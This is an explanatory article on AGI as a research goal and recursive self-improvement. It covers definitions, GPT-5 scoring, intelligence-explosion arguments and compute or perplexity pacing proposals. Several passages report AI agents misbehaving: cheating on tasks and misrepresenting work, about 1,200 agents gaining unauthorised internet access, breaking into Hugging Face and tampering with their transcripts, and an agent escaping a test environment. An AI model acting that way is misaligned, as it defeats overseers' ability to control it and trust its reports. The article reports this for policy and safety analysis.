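# Artificial general intelligence as a research goal, and what recursive self-improvement of AI hardware and software would involve

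## How AI systems are built and what self-improvement would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across the range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people, which tasks and at what cost. Several of the leading AI companies pursue it as an explicit goal. Many researchers expect AI to do a growing share of the work of building it through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each generation of systems helps to build a better one, which then helps more with the next. People who agree that RSI has begun in some form still disagree widely about how fast it could go and where it would stall, partly because they use the term for different things. Understanding the differences requires some knowledge of how companies build AI systems.

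### From raw data to a working system

Most of these systems are large language models or are built around one. A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. Developers can improve a system through software or hardware. Software improvements get more capability from the same chips through better training methods, better data or faster code. Hardware improvements provide more computing power, or compute, through better chips or more of them.

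Developers start by collecting text, code and images, removing duplicates and junk, and adding material written by earlier models. Better filters and better ways of generating new practice problems are both software improvements. Hardware matters at this stage mainly because models now do much of the filtering and writing, and they need chips to run on. Researchers disagree about whether data could run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites some who think a lack of high-quality data could hold capabilities back, and others who argue that most progress in algorithms consists of getting more out of existing data.

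The architecture is the plan of the network. It sets how many layers of weights the network has and how they combine to turn an input into an output. Nearly all large models use some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Improving the software means finding an architecture that learns as much with less computation. Hardware matters less directly: a design's usefulness depends partly on how fast real chips can run it, and chipmakers add circuits for the operations that popular architectures use most.

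Researchers can't work out on paper which changes will help, so they train many smaller models, compare them, and apply the best changes at larger scales. These experiments can take most of a developer's research compute. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, in an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, put their share of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at 90 per cent, with only 10 per cent going to final training runs. Better software at this stage would let researchers learn more from smaller runs, or would set up experiments and interpret the results without a person. Better hardware would let researchers run more experiments at once, or larger ones. An AI system with many good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them.

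The main training run comes next. The training program feeds the model trillions of fragments of text, the model predicts each fragment from the ones before it, and after every batch the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the next predictions more accurate. A large run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and more hardware allows a bigger run. Software progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. They base this figure only on how well the model predicts text, and note that a fuller account would also have to include what models can do and the scale at which they train.

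After the main training run, a model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions or complete long tasks. Developers change this in post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a program can score the attempts, for example by running tests or verifying a proof, the model can practise on as many such tasks as developers can write and chips can run. A richer set of tasks or a grader that is harder to fool would be a software improvement, while more hardware would allow more attempts.

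Ordinary code around the finished model gives it instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser or a terminal. This code turns the model into an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps. Some of the most literal cases of self-improvement so far occur here, since a system can rewrite its own instructions or surrounding code without changing the model's weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reviewed a range of such systems in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and found that most level off quickly. One method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, stops producing improvements after a few rounds, and the more ambitious systems still depend on tests that people supply. Better hardware lets an agent take more steps, or lets more agents run side by side, for the same money.

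The last stage is inference, which means running the trained model to get answers or work from it. A software improvement at this stage is code that uses more of the chip's capacity. Such gains can reach a fixed limit, since a program that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can only get twice as fast. A hardware improvement is a chip that runs the model faster or on less power. Once agents do research, inference helps produce the next model, and doubling its efficiency is like doubling the research staff. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes between more AI labour and smarter AI. He observes that several recent models of self-improvement describe only growth in efficiency, and he would call the result a "labour explosion".

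### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The hope of building a machine that improves itself is as old as the field. Self-improvement was among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, according to Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*. The classic argument that such a process would run away came nine years later from the British statistician I. J. Good, a former colleague of Alan Turing, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs like this:

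1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first two premises support the claim about better machines fairly well. If people managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, and it is much better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, unless that work was already close to the best possible. The step from that claim to the last line is weaker. Ord points out that Good assumes the designing can be repeated, with each machine building the next. Even if it can, the gains must also hold up from one round to the next.

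A made-up series of scores shows why. Suppose the ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor 110, the one after that 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, but none reaches 120. The argument for an explosion also needs the premise that greater ability brings a sufficient increase in the ability to design. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made a premise of this kind explicit and called it the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, presents the thesis alongside Good's own words.

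Whether the thesis is true depends on facts about research, not just on Good's definitions. Cunningham and colleagues single out two ways it could fail. First, ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so a better designer faces a harder problem. Second, some other input, such as compute for experiments, may not keep up, which would hold back even an excellent designer. Good's argument covers only design, and building an AI system requires other inputs too.

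### One phrase, three meanings

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later than the idea. Cunningham and colleagues call its origin unclear but credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, with popularizing it and quite possibly coining it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it to define a "seed AI", a system designed to understand itself, improve itself and do so recursively. He thought the most likely outcome was a single seed AI becoming superintelligent in an "ultrarapid takeoff". He returned to the subject in a series of blog essays in December 2008. According to the summary on the LessWrong forum's wiki, he argued in one of them, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, that a process able to improve other processes will either stall or explode when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to produce anything that looks like progress at a human pace.

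Since then, writers have used the phrase much more broadly. Cunningham collected definitions of this and related terms from nearly thirty publications and found that writers coin most of these terms and never use them again. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on, and it has at least three meanings.

In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) covers any technology that contributes to its own progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this a feedback loop, in which a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. Most technologies arguably qualify, and AI has for years. Ord, who prefers a very inclusive use of "RSI", lists cases going back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. In 2022, AI designed a faster method of multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a model's running time.

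A much stricter sense of the term requires full automation of AI research. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic used it for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. They added that no such system existed yet and that its arrival was not inevitable. Clark has also distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI only gives laboratories a compounding speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues define a related condition, automatability, in which AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost. Laboratories might reach that point and still employ people because of regulation or slowness to change.

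The sense that matters most in the dispute about AGI is self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress has this property when AI systems are enough to speed it up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. In the same table, "intelligence explosion" refers only to the mathematical extreme in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Most writers use the term more loosely, for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

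A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, and the clearest examples are in another of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion*. One is a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip. A compiler that makes programs run faster can compile its own code and so become faster itself. It has then contributed to its own improvement without an engineer's involvement. But a second pass adds no more speed, because the faster compiler applies the same optimizations. Yudkowsky compares it to a person who buys one bond and spends the interest.

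Chip design is a harder case because the feedback continues, with engineers using computers to design the chips for better computers. Yudkowsky asked how much the pace of progress would change if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, or had none newer than ten years old. He guessed that a doubling that normally took eighteen months would take seventeen with the future computers and nineteen with the old ones. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on computers that old, and Yudkowsky allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real obstacle. His numbers were guesses, but economists have since measured something close to what he was trying to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research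 effort. For decades, engineers used better chips to design better chips without setting off self-sustaining acceleration.

For contrast, Yudkowsky imagines the engineers as software running on the chips they design. The first doubling of speed takes eighteen months. The next also takes eighteen months of the engineers' own time, but they now think twice as fast, so only nine calendar months pass. The one after that takes four and a half months, and so on, so that the infinite series of doublings takes three years in total. He called the scenario not "the tiniest bit realistic", and physical limits would stop it at some point. It still illustrates how an acceleration differs from an ordinary feedback loop, because the output has to keep speeding up whatever limits progress.

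Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. Progress at a laboratory staffed entirely by AI would slow down if each new idea took more effort than the last one saved. Acceleration, as defined above, also does not require removing people from the work, only that their number need not grow.

### Loops of different lengths

The products of AI research can feed back into that research quickly or slowly. The time one cycle takes, called the generation time, depends a good deal on how much physical equipment has to change.

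The shortest self-improvement loop is in software. An AI system finds a better training method or faster code, developers use it to build the next system, and that system looks for further improvements. Developers can do this on the chips they already own, without new construction or hardware deliveries. Small changes can go into use within days, while a new main training run takes weeks or months.

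In a longer loop, AI helps engineers design a chip that does more calculations per second or per watt, a factory makes the chip, and the next generation of AI trains and runs on it. Designing, checking, manufacturing and installing enough chips to fill a data centre normally takes a few years.

The longest loop runs through chip production, where AI helps to build more factories or better ones. This requires construction, specialised machinery from a few suppliers, electricity and a great deal of money, which may itself come from AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable systems raise output, higher output funds investment in compute, and more compute improves capability. They think this is self-evidently happening already within single companies, where better models bring in revenue that buys chips, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower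 than the one through algorithms. Demand already drives very fast growth in the world's AI computing capacity, which doubles about every seven months according to an Epoch AI estimate they cite.

The long loops matter less the further the short software loop can go without them, and researchers hold three main views on how far that is. The first is that better software would be enough, because AI systems working on a fixed stock of chips could find improvements fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. The second is that software research would soon run short of compute, so lasting acceleration would require a loop that also includes chips, factories and the money for them. The third is that progress will stay gradual, because the parts of research and the economy that AI cannot yet do, which the economist Charles Jones calls "weak links", will keep holding back the rest.

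## AGI as a goal, its competing definitions and the objections to it

The three views differ over how quickly AI could reach AGI and go beyond it. Companies adopted AGI as a goal before researchers had agreed on what would count as reaching it, and researchers still have not agreed. So two people who agree on what a system can do can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### From a book title to company missions

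The founders of AI in the 1950s hoped for machines with broad intelligence, but most of the field later worked on narrower problems such as chess or speech recognition. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could be used almost anywhere "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The book put more weight on an AGI's ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. Later definitions still differ over whether to emphasise performing the tasks people can do or learning to solve new problems.

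Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to pursue general intelligence. Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015, partly in reaction. Its founders worried that humans might lose control of AGI and thought a nonprofit would be a more trustworthy developer than Google's for-profit laboratory, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

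OpenAI's official purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to its Articles of Incorporation, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain quotes in *An Open Letter*. The letter also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the goal "isn't to be the ones to build it". The company chose to build AGI anyway, as its way of carrying out the mission. Other companies have since adopted the goal with fewer qualifications, including Meta, whose chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that it would pursue general intelligence.

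### Performance, learning and comparison with people

The most abstract definition leaves people out entirely. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent and μ for an environment, which is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate it. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, then adds up the results for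 all environments that a computer could simulate. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit environment gets about one in a million. A chess program scores badly however well it plays, because it can collect rewards in only a tiny fraction of those environments.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, since there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program for each. The score also gives most of its weight to very simple environments, which may have little to do with anything people want done. Finally, the formula ranks agents by intelligence but doesn't set a score above which an agent counts as AGI.

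François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence should not be measured by skill, because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from that experience. If two systems became equally good at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 rounds of practice and the other after 20 million, a test of skill would rank them equally, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, as long as it did not start with more relevant knowledge.

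To test for this, Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new case. His concern applies especially to language models, which have been trained on a large share of published text before nearly every test they take.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. It rates systems on breadth, either narrow or general, and on performance. An "emerging" system does at least as well as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult. The next two levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the top level requires outperforming everyone. A general system must reach a given level on most of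 a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as an emerging AGI and judged that nobody had yet built a competent one. The middle levels are harder to reach than they sound because systems are compared with skilled adults. In translation, for instance, the median is taken only among people who can translate.

The scale came without tests, and Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have proposed a way to supply them. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. Evaluators would test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks under the same conditions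 to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate the percentage of them that the system beats. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in each faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even then, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

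So far this is a plan for a test. They have published profiles only of imaginary systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Economic value and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because people can observe economic value outside a laboratory, in the prices employers and customers already pay for work. But it is harder to apply than it looks, because the mix of valuable work changes as machines take over parts of it, and the wording does not settle whether physical jobs count.

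This definition mattered for OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, then its largest investor. The agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology up to but not including AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. A declaration could therefore have ended Microsoft's access to the most valuable systems. The two companies reportedly settled on a financial test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.

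Hendrycks and colleagues object to any test of this kind because narrow technologies can also make a lot of money. The iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. A profit test could also exclude a very capable system that earned little because competitors sold something similar for less.

### How GPT-5 scored 57 per cent

Hendrycks and colleagues propose instead that an AGI should match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built over a century by analysing which test results tend to correlate. They break each domain into narrower abilities and describe tasks for each ability. Every domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

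| Domain | Example of what a system must do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Know basic science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a fact in a document, spot typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unfamiliar rule, plan a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keep track of a changing list, follow a film | 2 | 4 |
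| Long-term memory storage | Remember a person introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall ideas fluently without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpret pictures, rotate shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, keep a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, write and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 lost 20 points because it could not handle images or sound. It also scored zero for reasoning, where the tasks are meant to require more than learned habits. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher, and nearly two-thirds of the gain came from reasoning, mathematics and audio. Its 7 points for reasoning include full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), half marks for induction, and none for adaptation. The adaptation task resembles a psychologist's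 card-sorting test in which the person must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories, which is tested with tasks such as remembering a grocery list the user mentioned on an earlier day. Each model earned 4 points for retrieval, all of them for fluency. They got none for accuracy because they often made things up.

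The total score depends on how the domains are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weight them equally to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would drop to about 51. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. A score based on that comparison, using only the weakest domain, would be zero for both models and would miss all the progress between them. They recommend publishing the whole profile because a system could score 90 points and still be severely limited by having no lasting memory. The grading also requires judgement, and they expect different people to arrive at different scores.

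Hendrycks and colleagues give results for only these two models on the project's web page. In 2025 they thought a perfect score within a year was unlikely, because developers would first have to solve hard problems such as continual learning.

### GPT-6 Astra under three definitions

Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. On Morris and colleagues' scale it is at least an "emerging" AGI, since the much weaker ChatGPT of 2023 already qualified. To count as "competent" it would have to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and strong results in coding or mathematics cannot establish that it does so in the many other skilled fields.

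GPT-6 falls short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's own charter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that people have to intervene. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. This is good evidence that the model is not yet "highly autonomous" in one well-paid occupation, AI research, but weaker evidence about the rest of the economy.

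Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leaves out specialist know-how, so those same debugging failures would not count against GPT-6. The definition requires ordinary abilities, such as remembering last week's conversation. If GPT-6 could not do that, it would not be AGI, even if it could do a researcher's job.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to allow workarounds. For example, an agent might save notes to a file and reread them every morning. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because they care about what it can accomplish, not how. They accept that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, rather like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and external search as "capability contortions", which hide a missing ability and tend to break down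 on work that lasts days or weeks. An agent with good notes could therefore pass a memory test under the first approach and do badly under the second. The choice of definition also changes forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

### Should AGI be the goal at all?

Some researchers think the disagreement over definitions is a reason to drop the goal. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued this in 2025 in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, which describes six "traps". One is an illusion of consensus, in which researchers, companies and governments seem to share a goal because they use the same term for different things. They also argue that vagueness makes for bad science, since nobody can design a sound test for a property that has no settled meaning, or show that a claim about it is wrong.

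Their other objections would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. They think people present AGI as a purely technical target when choosing it involves judgements about what is worth building. Research goals can succeed because of funding and luck instead of merit. The promise of a general system gives developers an excuse to put off deciding what the system is for, a problem the critics call "generality debt". People outside a small community get little say in the choice. The critics want researchers to name more specific goals, pursue several different ones, and involve more people and disciplines in choosing them.

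Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the term is vague but conclude that it needs a measurable definition. Their scoring system addresses part of the complaint about bad science, since it lets someone check whether GPT-5 can rotate a shape or remember a name. It does less to address the illusion of consensus, since Burnell and colleagues published a rival list of ten faculties five months later that only partly overlaps with it. A test also cannot remove the value judgements. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues chose to give a share of the marks to rhythm and musical judgement but none to manual skill.

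Another defence of the goal draws on how AI has progressed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, rather than combining separate techniques for separate abilities. If that is right, generality has been a practical route to specific goals, and someone who wants a better coding assistant has a reason to work on general models. This is a good argument for general methods, but it does not show that anyone should aim for a system that can replace people across the board. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues most want to open that part of the goal to debate.

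### Self-improvement as company policy

The argument over the goal has become more pressing because companies plan to reach it faster by automating AI research. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set internal targets of an automated research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building themselves.

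Automating research and reaching AGI are separate achievements. Hendrycks and colleagues use "Recursive AI" for self-improvement in its strictest sense, the full automation of AI research, and note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. A system that cannot recognise rhythm, for example, might still be able to run a laboratory. A test score that measures progress towards AGI could therefore be a poor warning of self-improvement.

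Chan and colleagues describe what could go wrong if automated research led to an intelligence explosion. The paper's roughly twenty signatories include Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some of the people asking for government action therefore help lead the companies it would affect.

One risk is that dangers could grow faster than defences. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

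Another concern is that people could lose control of the systems. If people were less involved in research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and less expertise to fix them, and a system with harmful aims could "poison" the development of its successors. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI assigned about 1,200 agents to separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for private information, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident did not involve self-improvement, but the agents got around the kind of isolation that a laboratory would rely on if it left research to them.

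The remaining danger is that the first state or company to go through an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead over its rivals into a decisive one. Rivals who saw this coming might make threats or act beforehand.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even very capable systems would have to wait for experiments, materials and regulators. The same acceleration could also benefit safety research.

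Their first policy proposals would give outsiders more information about AI companies' research, because companies use their newest systems internally first and could automate much of their research without anyone outside knowing. They suggest standard reports covering matters including how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms are improving, and who supervises the systems. Outside auditors might work inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. They also want governments to prepare ways of slowing automated research, by making further development conditional on safeguards or limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Governments would also develop tools for verifying international agreements, and would need emergency plans and stronger defences against misuse before an explosion began. Chan and colleagues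 warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by holding back every company except a favoured one.

Anthropic has voluntarily done part of this. It has published measurements of how much research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

### Proposals to limit the pace

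Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on "pacing the frontier". Any such agreement would need a way to measure compliance, and compute is one possible measure. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log every job that runs on its chips and publish the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, pacing cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent, with 51 per cent going to serving customers. They acknowledge that basic record-keeping would not stop companies with a strong incentive to cheat, but estimate that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

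The rule would also need a definition of capabilities work, and companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their projects to fall outside it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the safest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety and for outside access to their models, but they would rather include harmless work by mistake than leave out work that speeds up progress.

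OpenAI has proposed limiting the models themselves. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run, and lower is better. A model that always gives a probability of one in eight to the fragment of text that actually comes next has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

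*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a common measure regardless of how much of the research AI does. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would commit not to pass an agreed limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

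Eight days later Altman and Brockman broadened the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and a requirement to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They write that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. Altman, Brockman and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had argued in an earlier essay that the public should set the limits for such systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

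There is some evidence of OpenAI's good faith in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, which reports that, by its own account, the company paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a closed test environment. But Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is an overstatement, because the plan requires proof of safeguards, but no company would have to change what it does until the plan has a specific limit and someone to enforce it.

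The measure also has technical problems. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 240. The loss per fragment is 2 if the passage is divided into 120 fragments but 1.5 if it is divided into 160, even though the model has predicted the passage equally well. A naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would correct for this.

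A more serious difficulty is that perplexity leaves out post-training, where models learn to carry out long tasks. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among public-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index still rose about half as fast as they did for the best public models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that hit the limit would probably put more effort into the kinds of training it did not cover.

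Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return for OpenAI's and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after its main training run, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete pacing system would have to make up for. He too points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He agrees with the proposal's purpose, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". That would still permit self-improvement under human supervision, so any agreement would have to specify how much supervision is enough.

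## The view that better software alone could accelerate AI progress

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI progress could speed up even if the supply of AI chips froze on the day AI became able to do all of AI research. Their paper is the main reply to sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who have usually argued that AI could not get far ahead of a hardware industry that takes years to produce a new chip.

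Chan and colleagues made the case again in September 2026, with a mathematical supplement. Eth and Davidson also signed that paper, so the two papers share one line of argument and don't independently support each other. Both are fairly cautious. Forethought calls a software explosion "at least decently likely" even if hardware stops improving, provided people don't step in to prevent it, while Chan and colleagues say preliminary evidence suggests one is possible. They hold hardware fixed to see how far software alone could go, but none of them expects chips to stop improving, and they think growing compute would make an explosion more likely.

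Whether better software alone could accelerate AI progress matters for regulation, because many proposed rules would apply only to systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If software improved quickly enough, a company could build far more dangerous systems without crossing that threshold.

### Why software would come first

The software loop has the shortest delay because developers can use an improved system for further research almost immediately. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore separates it from the loops that run through chip technology and chip production.

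AI research could also be one of the first jobs that AI takes over completely. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers do nearly all of it on computers and can often measure whether an idea worked. AI companies know this job better than any other, have detailed records of how their own staff do it, and would gain a large advantage over competitors by automating it.

AI research may need less originality than outsiders imagine. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark argues that the field mostly advances through methodical engineering: researchers scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it. Ideas as important as the transformer are rare. He doubts that AI can produce such ideas yet, but thinks it could improve itself more slowly without them. He sees at least a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement.

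AI software was already improving quickly when people did all the work. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of language models doubled about every six months, and Chan and colleagues use a more recent figure of 4.5 months for training efficiency. The question is how a much larger workforce would change that pace.

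### How many researchers would fit on existing chips

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce from the amount of text that models can produce. Models read and write in fragments of text called tokens. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives the number of researchers:

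10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7

That is 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ now. A day's work could take ten times fewer or ten times more tokens, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

Even the low end of that range may be too high, because the calculation uses all of OpenAI's computing capacity, leaving none for its customers. It also assumes that a system as good as an expert would need about as much computing power as today's models. Forethought points out that if the first such systems had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

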